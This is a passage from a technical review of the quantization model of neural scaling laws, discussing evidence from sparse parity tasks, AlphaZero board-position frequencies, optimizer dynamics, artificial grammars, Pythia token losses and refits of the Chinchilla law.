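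That result appears to conflict with the p^(−0.81) law that Michaud and colleagues found, but Nam and colleagues measured when learning began, while Michaud and colleagues measured when it was nearly complete. The two groups also used different loss functions. Nam and colleagues mostly trained their two-layer networks with plain gradient descent instead of Adam, which may matter because Adam enlarges updates where gradients have been small.

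The solvable model fits the beginning of learning better than the end. Real networks take longer to reach full strength, since several hidden units share a rule and some of them learn it slowly. With far fewer than 800 examples, real networks make almost no progress on a subtask, whereas the model predicts some. When the networks do improve, they improve more abruptly than the model predicts. Nam and colleagues suggest that a network may treat a few examples of a rare subtask as noise in the common ones. The parameter results also vary considerably between runs, because narrow networks occasionally learn a rare subtask instead of a more common one.

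Five subtasks are also too few to show that the model describes a long tail. Nam and colleagues suggest that the model works because a network mostly finishes learning one subtask before starting the next, so the subtasks have little chance to interfere. This is plausible for the first few. With α = 0.6, the second subtask starts about three times as late as the first, but the 101st starts only 1.6% later than the 100th. A network with hundreds of subtasks would be learning many at once, so the model's assumption that subtasks are learned independently would need separate evidence.

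### Board positions in AlphaZero

Researchers can use board games to count frequencies in data that nobody designed to follow a power law. AlphaZero learns a game by playing against itself, using a neural network to guide its search through possible moves. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained and analysed AlphaZero agents with networks of different sizes. In Connect Four and Pentago, where players try to form a line of pieces, playing strength rises as a power of the number of parameters.

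Neumann and Gros counted how often each board position occurred. Across four games, the frequencies followed power laws with rank exponents between 0.75 and 1.05, which corresponds to α between −0.25 and 0.05. The derivation of the loss law requires a positive α, so if each position counts as one quantum, the derivation does not apply to most of this range. Positions may depend on shared skills with a different frequency distribution, but Neumann and Gros could not count those skills.

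The power law in position frequencies comes mainly from the branching of the game. A simple example is a game in which every position allows seven moves, players choose at random and no two sequences of moves lead to the same position. The starting position occurs in every game, each of the seven positions after the first move occurs in one game in seven, and each of the 49 after the second occurs in one in 49. Frequency is then roughly proportional to 1/rank, though it falls in steps. In real games, the rules and the players' preferences smooth out the steps. Random play in Connect Four and Pentago also gives an approximate power law, so neither human strategy nor training is needed.

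To test whether these frequencies affect scaling, Neumann and Gros changed the temperature, which controls how randomly an agent chooses moves. At low temperatures the agents repeat popular games more often, which makes the tail of the frequency curve steeper. In Connect Four, the exponent relating playing strength to model size changed along with the slope of this tail. The agents' probability of choosing an optimal move stayed the same over this temperature range, so Neumann and Gros conclude that the change in frequencies caused the change in scaling.

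This is suggestive, but it does not test how networks learn, because Neumann and Gros changed the temperature only after training. The relation between the two exponents was also curved, whereas the quantization model predicts a straight line. At temperatures below 0.05, a small set of popular games made up 75% to 90% of all visited positions, so it is unclear how much the tail affected the results. A chess experiment by Ruoss and colleagues, which Neumann and Gros cite, provides more direct evidence that training frequencies matter. Networks trained on positions sampled equally often solved puzzles better than networks trained on positions sampled in proportion to their frequency in human games.

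The errors on individual positions agree most clearly with the frequency explanation. In Connect Four, Neumann and Gros compared the agents' predictions of who would win with the correct answers from a solver, a program that works out the result of perfect play. Larger agents made smaller errors, and errors generally increased as positions became rarer.

The agents did better on common positions than on rare ones, even though the common ones are harder. Common positions occur early in the game and have many possible continuations, while rare ones tend to occur later and are much easier for the solver. The agents' errors rose gradually with rank, whereas the simplest version of the theory predicts a sharp boundary between learned and unlearned quanta. Neumann and Gros attribute the lack of a sharp boundary to board positions not being independent quanta.

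### Games in which larger agents did worse

Playing strength in Oware and Checkers improved with model size up to a point and then declined. Oware is a game of capturing seeds, and in both games the board gradually empties. The number of possible positions first grows and then shrinks, so many games end in the same few positions. For example, there are only 1,728 ways to place three seeds on an Oware board. Some late positions are therefore among the most frequent, even though they have little strategic importance and search can handle them easily.

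In Oware, the 100 most common positions are all openings. Soon after them in the frequency ranking, the share of late positions suddenly rises above 80%, and the frequency curve has a bump. At this transition, the errors of all but the largest agents jump by up to a factor of ten. Neumann and Gros explain the jump by saying that smaller agents have enough capacity for the openings but not for the less common late positions. Larger agents predict the late positions better but the openings worse, and in Oware the openings matter more for winning.

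The quantization model does not explain this loss of accuracy on openings, because in that model a larger network keeps the common quanta and adds rarer ones. As the largest Oware agent trained, its errors on early positions first fell and then rose, while its errors on late positions kept falling. Neumann and Gros suggest that the agent forgot part of what it had learned. As the agents improve, the likely winner from an opening position changes, so the network has to keep revising its predictions, whereas the outcome from a late position hardly changes. Earlier research has found that changing targets can leave some units permanently inactive. This mechanism is still a hypothesis, and it depends on the changing targets of self-play, which are absent when a network trains on a fixed body of text.

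Removing all late turns from the training data did not solve the problem in Oware. Neumann and Gros suggest that the skills that large agents focus on too much correspond only partly to late positions. Their error analysis also leaves out positions that occurred only once in training, which make up most of the positions the agents encountered.

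## What decides when a rare feature is learned

If each training step pushes the model towards a feature in proportion to the feature's frequency p, the time to learn it is proportional to 1/p. Plain gradient descent follows this rule on simple problems. Language models may deviate from it because their optimizers rescale each update, their skills share parameters, and some skills build on others. In the parity experiments, learning time grew only as p^(−0.81), so the networks learned rare subtasks earlier than the rule predicts.

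### Gradient descent on rare tokens

Kunstner and Bach (2025) worked out how the optimizer affects the training of a linear bigram model, which predicts the next token from the current token alone. Its parameters form a table with one row for each current token and one column for each possible next token. Training should turn each row into the probabilities of the tokens that follow. The table starts at zero, the loss is the squared error, and every step uses the whole dataset, so training is deterministic. Counting token pairs would give the same table without training, but slow progress on rare tokens is easy to follow in this model.

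The rows do not affect one another. A token with frequency p_k appears in a fraction p_k of the samples, so the gradient for its row is p_k times the row's remaining error. Each step multiplies that error by 1 − η·p_k, where η is the learning rate. All rows share one learning rate, and the most common token limits how large it can be. If η exceeds 2/p_1, that token's row overshoots by more at every step. Kunstner and Bach set η = 1/p_1, which corrects the first row in one step and leaves a fraction (1 − p_k/p_1)^t of the error in the k-th row after t steps. Under Zipf's law p_k/p_1 is 1/k, so the 10,000th token takes about 10,000 steps to reduce its error to about 37% of the initial value.

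After t steps, the model has learned roughly the t most common tokens. In a vocabulary of V tokens that follow Zipf's law, these make up about ln t/ln V of all occurrences. Kunstner and Bach assume that the probabilities within each row follow the same power law as the tokens, which gives all rows the same initial error. For very large V, cutting the reducible loss to a fraction ε of its initial value then takes a number of steps proportional to V^(1−ε). For V = 32,000, summing their formula over the whole vocabulary gives about 40 steps to remove half of the reducible loss, 3,800 to remove 90% and 23,000 to remove 99%.

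The loss on this curve falls roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time, so the curve is not a power law. When the tail parameter α is positive, Kunstner and Bach get the same exponent as the earlier derivation, α/(1+α), and the vocabulary size V no longer matters. When the frequencies are more equal than under Zipf's law (α below zero), the number of steps grows as V^(1+α), more slowly than V. Zipf's law is the worst case for gradient descent because the frequencies are unequal enough to make rare tokens slow to learn, but those tokens together still account for much of the loss.

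### Keeping only the sign of the gradient

Kunstner and Bach use sign descent as a simpler stand-in for Adam's rescaling of updates. It uses only the sign of the gradient, not its size, and moves every parameter up or down by the same amount η. In the bigram model, a token's frequency affects only the size of the gradients in its row, so it doesn't affect the update. The row for the 10,000th most frequent token changes as fast as the row for the most frequent one, and the model learns both at the same time.

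Sign descent is limited instead by its fixed step size, η. Once a parameter is within η of its target, it oscillates around the target with an error of about η/2. A smaller η reduces this error, but parameters with distant targets must still reach them in T steps, so η must be roughly the largest target divided by T. Each row has V entries, nearly all with tiny targets, and their oscillations together contribute a squared error of about V·η²/4, which is proportional to V/T². Reducing the loss to a fraction ε therefore takes a number of steps proportional to √(V/ε).

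For V = 32,000, sign descent needs about 200 steps to remove 90% of the reducible loss and about 700 to remove 99%. This is about 20 to 35 times faster than gradient descent, well short of the hundredfold speed-up that Kunstner and Bach quote for vocabularies of common size. The advantage also depends on the data. When α is positive, the number of steps still grows in proportion to √V for sign descent but not for gradient descent, so gradient descent is better for a large enough vocabulary.

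Kunstner and Bach checked the predictions on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The losses under both optimizers stayed close to the predicted curves, and the number of steps grew with vocabulary size at about the predicted rates. The real frequencies only roughly satisfy their assumptions, so this agreement suggests the result does not depend on an exact power law. They did not analyse momentum, small random batches or the cross-entropy loss that language models use.

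### Skills that share parameters

The bigram model gives each token its own parameters, which is why sign descent can treat rare and common tokens alike. *Physics of Skill Learning* shows how much this matters with the four-term loss x₁² + 0.1·x₂² + 0.01·x₃² + 0.001·x₄². If each x is a parameter, sign descent reduces all four terms at the same pace. If each parameter instead affects a mixture of the four x's, sign descent reduces the terms one after another, and each starts to fall only when the previous one is close to zero. Gradient descent's loss curves are the same in both cases.

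The queue forms because the gradients from different skills add up before the optimizer takes the sign. Suppose a common skill contributes 0.9 to the gradient of some parameter and a rare skill contributes −0.1. The sum is positive, so the parameter moves in the direction that improves the common skill, and the rare skill has no effect on the update. As the network masters the common skill, the gradient from that skill shrinks towards zero. The rare skill then determines most of the signs, and the network learns it at full speed.

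*Physics of Skill Learning* calls this the Domino effect. In a simulated model with 1,000 parameters and two skills, the second skill takes at most about twice as long as the first under sign descent, however rare it is. Under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small random batch, the second skill's learning time grows approximately as 1/p. Adam falls between the two. The effect also appears in a real two-layer network trained with Adam on two parity tasks, which took about twice as long to learn the rarer task when that task had a tenth of the other's weight.

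If a network learns skills one after another and each takes the same number of steps t₀, it has learned n = S/t₀ skills after S steps. The reducible loss is proportional to n^(−α), so it falls as S^(−α) instead of S^(−α/(1+α)). With α = 0.4, cutting the reducible loss tenfold then takes about 320 times as many steps instead of 3,200 times as many.

The two rules are much harder to tell apart when α is small. With α = 0.083, they give exponents of 0.083 and 0.077. Under a frequency law close to Zipf's, 1/p_k is nearly proportional to rank, so the time before a skill's turn to be learned and the time for enough of its gradient to accumulate both grow roughly in proportion to rank. It would therefore be hard to tell from a step exponent measured on a language model whether its skills compete in this way.

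A strict queue requires each skill to be far more common than the next, which isn't true in the tail of a power law, where neighbours are almost equally common. *Physics of Skill Learning* also proposes a model without this restriction. Let u_k be the unlearned part of the k-th skill, which starts at 1 and falls to 0. It changes at the rate

du_k/dt = −c·p_k·u_k / (p_1·u_1 + p_2·u_2 + … + w),

where c is a constant and w stands for the part of each update that noise uses up. Each skill receives a share of a fixed amount of progress, in proportion to its current gradient. If w = 0, adding up the equation over all skills gives a total rate of −c, whatever the frequencies are. The number of skills learned then grows linearly with S even if the network learns many of them at once, so the exponent α does not depend on a strict queue.

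If w is a positive constant, the equation implies that the speed-up is temporary. The sum in the denominator shrinks as the network learns, and w eventually exceeds it. From then on, each skill's rate is close to c·p_k·u_k/w, which is proportional to its frequency, and the loss exponent returns to α/(1+α). In the simulations of *Physics of Skill Learning*, w was smaller with lower learning rates and larger batches. Lowering the learning rate late in training could therefore help rare skills most, because their gradients are the smallest.

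In *Physics of Skill Learning*, the best-performing Adam settings on multitask sparse parity gave step exponents between α/(1+α) and α. Such values would result either from a gradual change from one regime to the other or from an optimizer whose updates depend partly on gradient size.

Competition has a more lasting effect when there are more skills than parameters, because the skills' directions in parameter space then have to overlap. *Physics of Skill Learning* simulated up to 100 skills with ten parameters. The model never learned some skills and became worse at others than it was at the start, because progress on stronger skills moved the parameters the wrong way for these skills. In such cases, whether a rare skill is ever learned depends partly on which common skills it overlaps with.

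### Rare features and weak features

A feature can contribute little to the loss because it seldom occurs or because it has only a small effect each time. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) analysed the second case in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*. Their target function is a two-layer network that sums many terms, each of which depends on the input along one of a set of orthogonal directions. Every sample involves every term, but the weights of the terms fall as a power of rank. Another two-layer network learns the function by SGD, using a new random sample at each step.

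If the k-th weight is a_k ∝ k^(−(1+α)/2), an unlearned term adds a_k² ∝ k^(−(1+α)) to the squared loss, which matches the scaling for a feature with frequency p_k in the earlier derivation. Ren and colleagues prove that the time to learn the k-th term is proportional to 1/a_k, up to logarithmic factors. After S steps, the network has therefore learned a number of terms proportional to S^(2/(1+α)), and the loss falls as S^(−2α/(1+α)). This exponent is twice the one for rare features.

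A network can learn two features at very different times even if they contribute equally to the loss. This happens because the gradient for a weak term is proportional to the term's weight, whereas its contribution to the loss is proportional to the square of that weight. Suppose a feature contributes a millionth as much to the loss as the largest one. If it is as strong as the largest but a million times rarer, plain gradient descent takes about a million times as long to learn it. If it is present in every sample with a thousandth of the weight, SGD in this model takes only about a thousand times as long.

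Ren and colleagues also show how the initial weights affect the order in which terms are learned. Each neuron in the network being trained starts in a random direction that overlaps slightly with each target direction. In the simplest case of their theorem, the waiting time is proportional to 1/(a_k × overlap²). Doubling the initial overlap cuts the waiting time to a quarter, so chance can lead the network to learn a weaker term before a stronger one. In a network with many neurons, however, some neuron starts reasonably close to each target direction, so chance changes the waiting times by only logarithmic factors. Narrow networks have fewer neurons that might start close, which fits the noisier results that Michaud and colleagues found when they varied width.

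Each term is learned abruptly after a long plateau. Nam and colleagues assumed in their solvable model that the subtasks are independent, whereas Ren and colleagues prove that they are approximately independent in their network. Once a neuron matches a target direction, the corresponding error disappears from the squared loss and no longer attracts other neurons. The proof requires far fewer terms than input dimensions, so it does not cover the case in *Physics of Skill Learning* where the directions must overlap.

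### Skills that depend on other skills

When a skill has prerequisites, how soon a network learns it depends on whether the network has learned those prerequisites, as well as on the skill's frequency and strength. In the compositional parity task from *On the creation of narrow AI*, a sample can activate several subtasks at once, and the label is the parity of all their bits. Suppose a sample has 100 task bits and combines two subtasks of three bits each. A network that has learned neither subtask must find the six relevant bits among about 1.2 billion possible sets, compared with about 162,000 for a single subtask. Networks don't search these sets one by one, but the difference helps explain why a combination is hard to learn directly. *On the creation of narrow AI* found that networks learn combinations much faster when trained on a broader mixture that includes the simpler subtasks.

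If a model lacks the prerequisites for a rare skill, examples of those prerequisites may therefore help more than extra examples of the skill itself. Dependencies between skills can also produce the sequential learning described in *Physics of Skill Learning*, even when the skills' frequencies don't differ much, so sequential learning alone does not show that skills are competing for updates.

Text has a layered structure, in which words form phrases and phrases form sentences. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) studied an artificial grammar with a similar structure in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*. A class label expands into a short tuple of hidden symbols (a pair in most of their experiments). Each hidden symbol expands in turn, and after h rounds the result is a string of visible tokens. Every level has v symbols, and every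 symbol has m possible expansion rules. The rules are equally common at all levels except one, where the frequency f_k of the k-th most common rule falls as k^(−(1+α)).

The first task is to recover the class label from the visible string. A network can work out that two different pairs of tokens come from the same hidden symbol because both pairs have the same correlation with the label. These correlations are weak, and in a small dataset they disappear in sampling noise. When the rare rules are at the lowest level, the variance of the correlation for a pair produced by the k-th rule is f_k²/(v³·m^(h−1)), while D samples give a noise variance of f_k/(v²·D). The two are equal when

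D = v·m^(h−1)/f_k.

The amount of data needed to learn a rule is still inversely proportional to the rule's frequency, but it is also multiplied by a factor that depends on the structure above the rule. With two levels, 25 symbols and 25 rules per symbol, this factor is 625, so a rule that accounts for one in 1,000 of a symbol's expansions takes about 625,000 samples to learn. With 100 symbols and 100 rules per symbol, the factor is 10,000. An exposure threshold measured for one kind of feature may therefore be far too low for another that is equally common but more deeply embedded.

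For classification, power-law rule frequencies produce a power law in the error. Once D is well above v·m^(h−1), the error falls as D^(−α/(1+α)), the same exponent as for Hutter's memorising learner, even though almost none of the test strings appeared in training. If all rules are equally common, the error stays high until a single drop at around v·m^h samples. Convolutional networks followed the predicted curves closely. In two-level grammars, moving the unequal rules from the bottom level to the top gave a similar curve.

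When the task is instead to predict the last token from the preceding ones, the network first learns how that token depends on its immediate neighbours by memorising the common combinations. The excess loss then falls as D^(−α/(1+α)), which Cagnetta and colleagues confirmed with one-layer transformers. Next, the network uses more distant tokens, which are connected to the last token through higher levels of the grammar. Each further level requires m² times as much data because the correlations weaken with distance.

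In the main experiment, with v = 32 and m = 8, each further level takes 64 times as much data and reduces the remaining excess loss by a factor of about four. The long-run data exponent is therefore ln 4/ln 64, or one third, whatever the value of α. Deeper transformers followed this slope both when all rules were equally common and when one rule per symbol had all the probability. The frequency law does change the loss floor and the shape of the curve within each stage.

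Rare rules still take longer to learn in this setting. With α = 1, the rarest of a symbol's eight rules is 64 times rarer than the most common one, so the network needs 64 times as much data to use it at a given distance. Moving up one level also takes 64 times as much data, so the network learns to use the rarest combinations at one distance at about the same time as the most common combinations at the next. Each further level multiplies the data needed by 64 again, while the gap between common and rare rules stays at a factor of 64.

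This result depends on each symbol having only a fixed number of rules. The quantization model assumes an endless list of features, so the gap in frequency between the most common and the rarest has no limit. As datasets grow, ever rarer features remain to be learned in the quantization model, whereas structure over ever longer distances remains in the artificial grammar. The grammar is also simpler than language, with a fixed tree shape and unequal rule probabilities at only one level. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) examines the role of long-distance structure in real text and gives a formula for the data exponent that does not include feature frequencies.

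### Delays and gaps that leave the slope unchanged

Optimizers, initial weights and prerequisites can all keep a network from learning features in order of frequency, but this may barely show in the loss curve. Suppose that learning the k-th quantum takes x_k times as long as its frequency predicts, and that the delay factors x_k vary independently of rank. For quanta with a delay factor of x, S training steps have the same effect as S/x steps would without the delay. The reducible loss therefore still falls as S^(−α/(1+α)), and the delays only multiply it by the average of x^(α/(1+α)).

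With α = 0.083, long delays change this average surprisingly little. If a random half of the quanta took 100 times as long to learn as predicted, the reducible loss would be only 21% higher and the slope would be the same. The loss curve would still agree with the theory, even though a quantum's frequency would be a poor predictor of when the network learns it.

A network could even miss some quanta permanently. Suppose it never learns every q-th quantum on the list, at ranks q, 2q, 3q and so on. The total frequency of the missing quanta is

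[q^(−(1+α)) + (2q)^(−(1+α)) + (3q)^(−(1+α)) + …] / ζ(1+α) = q^(−(1+α)).

This sum does not depend on n, the rank the network has reached, so it raises the loss floor by (ℓ₀ − ℓ₁)·q^(−(1+α)). The remaining quanta follow the same frequency law, but there are fewer at each level of rarity. Those beyond rank n contribute 1 − 1/q times the original tail mass to the loss, and this contribution still falls as n^(−α).

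If α = 0.083 and the network misses every tenth quantum, the floor rises by about 8% of the difference between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁. The loss above the new floor is 10% lower than before and has the same exponent. A clean scaling curve therefore cannot show that a network has learned all the features of a given frequency. Anyone fitting this curve without knowing about the gaps would include the loss from the missing tenth in L∞ and attribute it to the unpredictability of the text.

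## Evidence from language models

The synthetic tasks show that a network can learn a list of skills roughly in order of frequency when those frequencies follow a power law. Nobody has such a list for text, so the evidence from language models is indirect. Michaud and colleagues gathered much of it from the Pythia models, which were all trained on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text.

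### Loss on single tokens

Michaud and colleagues ran models with 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters on about 10 million tokens of test text and recorded the loss on every token. If each token depended on a single quantum and all quanta had the same gain, every token would have a loss of either ℓ₀ or ℓ₁. A histogram of the losses would have two peaks, and increasing the model's size would only move some tokens from the higher-loss peak to the lower-loss one.

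The actual histogram peaks at losses close to zero. This peak grows with model size, but the remaining tokens spread over a broad range without forming a second peak. The tokens with near-zero loss contribute very little to the mean loss. Most of it comes from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, to which the model gave a probability between one in 32 and about one in 1,000. The histogram rules out the simplest version of the theory, which describes multitask sparse parity well, but it does not refute the theory as a whole, because quanta with unequal gains could blur the second peak.

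On some tokens, the loss stays high through several model sizes and then drops sharply at the next, but on most it falls a little at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues borrowed two terms for these cases from genetics, where a monogenic trait such as cystic fibrosis depends on one gene and a polygenic trait depends on several. They interpret a sharp drop as a sign that the token is monogenic and depends on a single quantum, which the larger model has learned and the smaller one has not. They interpret a gradual decline as a sign that the token is polygenic and depends on several quanta, which networks learn at different sizes.

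This reading can accommodate any curve that goes down. Discrete learning seemed to predict abrupt drops, but most tokens do not show them, and calling those tokens "polygenic" explains the absence without any new evidence. Seven models give a curve only six intervals, so a token that improves in four of them could depend on four quanta, four hundred, or something with no separate parts. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that the classification presupposes their first two hypotheses. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they grant that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler account.

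The classification would be stronger evidence if something other than the shape of the loss curve determined which tokens count as monogenic. For example, the loss on all monogenic tokens that depend on the same quantum should drop at the same model size, a prediction that could turn out to be false.

Even the abrupt curves are doubtful evidence when each model size has only one training run. Two runs of the same size with different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data, do not give the same loss on every token. If this variation produced an apparent jump on just one token in 100,000, a sample of 10 million tokens would still contain a hundred examples. Michaud and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023. In 2026, Michaud examined it using several runs of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and found that many of the apparent jumps depended on the seed.

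That result rules out many of the cleanest-looking examples, but it does not show that learning is gradual. If a quantum lies near the limit of what a model of a given size can learn, one run may learn it completely and another not at all, as happens with rare subtasks in narrow networks on sparse parity. Across many seeds, the losses on a token that needs this quantum would then fall into two groups, whereas ordinary noise would scatter them around one average. The average over seeds cannot distinguish these cases, because the share of runs that learn the quantum may rise smoothly with model size. Distinguishing them would require the full distribution of losses across seeds at several model sizes.

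### Abrupt abilities and the choice of metric

Schaeffer and colleagues raised a separate doubt in 2023, when they argued that sudden improvements on whole tasks are artefacts of the metric. If the same answers are scored with partial credit instead of by exact match, the improvement appears gradual.

This criticism does not apply to the loss on a single token, which is a continuous function of one probability. It has no threshold for success and does not require several tokens in a row to be correct. If the loss on one token drops abruptly in every seed, the metric cannot explain the drop.

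A gradual curve under a more lenient metric is also weak evidence that learning is gradual. A score averaged over many questions can rise smoothly while the network acquires its skills one at a time, just as the mean loss falls smoothly on sparse parity. Srivastava and colleagues found that performance improves steadily with scale on some tasks and sharply at a particular size on others. Michaud and colleagues interpret this finding using the quantization model, in which performance on a task improves steadily if its quanta are spread widely over the frequency ranking, and sharply if the task depends on one quantum or on several with similar ranks.

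The scaling law would still follow if learning turned out to be gradual, because the derivation by Zou and colleagues allows for partly learned patterns. Michaud has since presented a "weak quanta hypothesis" alongside the original, and the derivation is compatible with weaker claims because it doesn't need skills to be learned in jumps. It needs a power law in how much each skill contributes to the loss and a cutoff that moves down the ranking. But without jumps, the theory no longer explains why particular abilities should appear suddenly.

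### Clustering tokens by their gradients

Testing the frequency law directly requires identifying the quanta and counting how often each is used. Michaud and colleagues attempted this with Quanta Discovery from Gradients, the gradient-clustering method they also tried on sparse parity.

The method takes a lot of computation, so they applied it only to the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters. They chose 10,000 tokens from the test text on which the model's loss was below 0.1 nats, meaning that it gave the correct token a probability above 90%. They used low-loss tokens because a model that gets a prediction wrong may have no mechanism for it, and because they expected these tokens to be monogenic more often than others. They excluded tokens that complete a three-token sequence from earlier in the passage, since the model could predict these by copying. Such tokens are very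 common, and in early trials the method did not group them well.

For each token i they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights in the model's attention and feed-forward layers and joined all its entries into one long vector. They then divided this vector by its length to obtain g_i. The length largely reflects how much error remains on the token, while the direction shows which parameters would change and how. The similarity of two tokens is

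s_ij = 1 − arccos(g_i·g_j)/π.

It equals 1 when the two gradients point the same way, 0.5 when they are at right angles and 0 when they are opposite.

This gives a 10,000 by 10,000 table of similarities. Spectral clustering treats the table as a network that connects every pair of tokens, with stronger connections between more similar tokens. It uses eigenvectors of a matrix built from these connections to place the tokens in a space with fewer dimensions, where strongly connected tokens lie close together. A standard algorithm then divides the tokens into groups. The user chooses the number of groups, which the model does not fix in advance.

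With 400 groups, many made sense, though not all. Most contained predictions of a single token, usually for the same reason. A more interesting group consisted of numbered sequences, where the correct token varied but the model always had to add one. In a second model, trained on simple stories, the method found a group for "time" after "Once upon a" and another for the comma after phrases such as "All of a sudden".

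The group sizes should follow the frequency law. If the Pythia exponent of 0.083 is α, they should fall with rank as k^(−1.083). Each choice for the number of groups gave a different curve, and some were clearly bent. Michaud and colleagues therefore drew many curves and measured a slope of −1.24 for their envelope between ranks 100 and 1,000.

They put the uncertainty of this slope at 0.2 or more, which is larger than the difference of 0.16. They estimated it from a simulation with 1,000 artificial subtasks of known size, where each sample's gradient was a random vector around its subtask's centre. They adjusted the noise and the number of dimensions until the curves resembled those of the language model, then varied the true rank exponent from 0.8 to 1.5. The slope of the envelope followed the true exponent with errors of about 0.2. On sparse parity, where the gradients came from a trained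 network, the method had given a slope of −1.1 instead of −1.4. If it flattened the Pythia curve by the same amount, the true slope would be about −1.5.

The sample is also too small. If the frequencies do fall as k^(−1.083) and the small model has learned a thousand quanta, about twelve of the 10,000 tokens would use the hundredth quantum and only one would use the thousandth. The slope therefore comes from a range in which most quanta have a handful of examples at best, too few for any clustering algorithm to recover frequencies reliably.

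The choice of tokens also matters, because the analysis used only those with a loss below 0.1 nats. These tokens contribute almost nothing to the mean loss, whose decline the theory is meant to explain. The groups therefore describe the skills behind a small model's easiest predictions, and copying, one of the most common skills, was deliberately excluded. The groups make it plausible that a language model has many separable skills of very unequal frequency, but the slope has little value as a measurement of α.

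### Comparing the parameter and data exponents

The quantization model predicts that the scaling exponents satisfy a_D = a_N/(1 + a_N), which can be tested with scaling-law fits, without a list of quanta. Michaud and colleagues compared this relation with exponents from many earlier studies and found the exponents too scattered to support or contradict the model. They noted that the exponents from Hoffmann and colleagues were slightly closer to this relation than to a_D = a_N, which some other theories predict.

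Hoffmann and colleagues had trained over 400 language models in 2022 to find the best balance between model size and data. Their formula, known as the Chinchilla law after a model they built with its help, adds one term for each resource to a floor E:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^(a_N) + B/D^(a_D)

They obtained 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, where the quantization model predicts 0.25.

Later work removed this support. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 245 of the training runs from a published figure, reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot. They left out five outliers and fitted the same formula to the other 240, which gave exponents of 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, each with a standard error of 0.02. For a parameter exponent of 0.35, the predicted data exponent is 0.26, which is too low by roughly five standard errors.

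The original fit was wrong because Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped too early. One of the lead authors has confirmed this. The refit also agrees better with their other results. It implies that a model should train on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio they used for Chinchilla, whereas their original formula implied about 70.

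Newer fits cover different text and training methods. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) fitted the Chinchilla law to the Farseer set of runs, which covers 404 combinations of model size and data, and to their own SK-Grid, which covers 134. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports a fit from an EU-funded project, and *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) reports one for models trained on program code. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the quantization model's relation to each parameter exponent.

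| Fit of the Chinchilla law | a_N | a_D | Predicted a_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, original | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, same runs | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Videau and colleagues, SK-Grid | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| *Scaling Laws for Code* | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

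In the newer fits, the data exponent is smaller than the parameter exponent, as the quantization model predicts, but on the three text datasets the gap is narrower than predicted. The OpenEuroLLM exponents have standard errors of 0.05 and 0.08, so that fit is compatible with both the predicted gap and equal exponents.

Changes to the theory could explain a data exponent that is too high. Competition between skills, as in *Physics of Skill Learning*, would make the two exponents equal, and a capacity efficiency γ below 1, as in the work of Zou and colleagues, would lower the parameter exponent. For the refitted Chinchilla data, γ would have to be 0.60. For code, the data exponent is too low, and γ would have to be 1.14, above its maximum of 1, though modest errors in the exponents could explain that. A match with the Chinchilla exponents would not be unique to the quantization model, since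 researchers also claim one for an account based on superposition.

The relation between the exponents also determines how best to divide a compute budget between model size and data, and researchers can measure the best division without the Chinchilla formula. In both the quantization model and the solvable model of Nam and colleagues, the best model size grows as C^(1/(2+α)), where C is compute. This is C^0.43 when α = 0.35. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded from their methods that don't use the formula that model size and data should grow equally, each as C^0.5. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed their analysis in various ways and upheld its guidance.

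Barkeshli and colleagues found that general-purpose regression predicted the held-out Chinchilla runs better than the formula did, and they obtained an exponent of 0.48. The quantization model would give the same exponent if α were 0.083, the Pythia value. The allocation evidence therefore conflicts with the model only if α is as large as the Chinchilla fits suggest.

### A tail parameter of 0.08 or 0.35

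With α = 0.083, the quanta beyond the thousandth most frequent account for 54% of all uses, and with α = 0.35 they account for 7%. Halving the reducible loss takes about 4,200 times as many quanta with α = 0.083 and about seven times as many with α = 0.35.

Much of the difference can come from the loss floor. The formula of Besiroglu and colleagues gives losses of 3.34 and 2.23 nats for models with 20 million and 2 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens as Pythia was. On logarithmic axes, a straight line through these two points has a slope of −0.088, almost the same as for Pythia, even though the part of the loss that depends on model size falls with an exponent of 0.35. The line is flatter because both losses include the same 1.95 nats from the floor and the data term.

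Michaud and colleagues give the Pythia exponent for the mean loss and mention no floor. They also excluded the largest of the seven models because it did not fit the power law. A curve that levels off towards a floor departs from a straight line at the large-model end, so the misfit may mean that the line was the wrong shape. Other differences between the studies could also matter, including the text, the tokenizer and the decision to count parameters without embeddings.

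The derivation concerns the reducible loss, so an exponent measured on the total loss does not estimate α. If α is really 0.35, the cluster sizes should have fallen as k^(−1.35). The measured slope of −1.24 is slightly closer to −1.35 than to −1.083, the value Michaud and colleagues compared it with.

The same difficulty affects the Pythia training curves. Their slopes against training steps lie between 0.037 and 0.06, below the 0.077 that an α of 0.083 would give. But the loss of a fixed-size model approaches a floor set by its size, and without subtracting that floor one can't tell whether the shortfall is real.

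### When parameters and data are both scarce

The derivation treated each resource as if the others were unlimited. If the limits on capacity and data are independent, the network learns the smaller of the two numbers of quanta that they allow. Fewer quanta mean a higher loss, so the loss is the larger of the two that the limits would produce separately:

L(N, D) = max(L(N), L(D))

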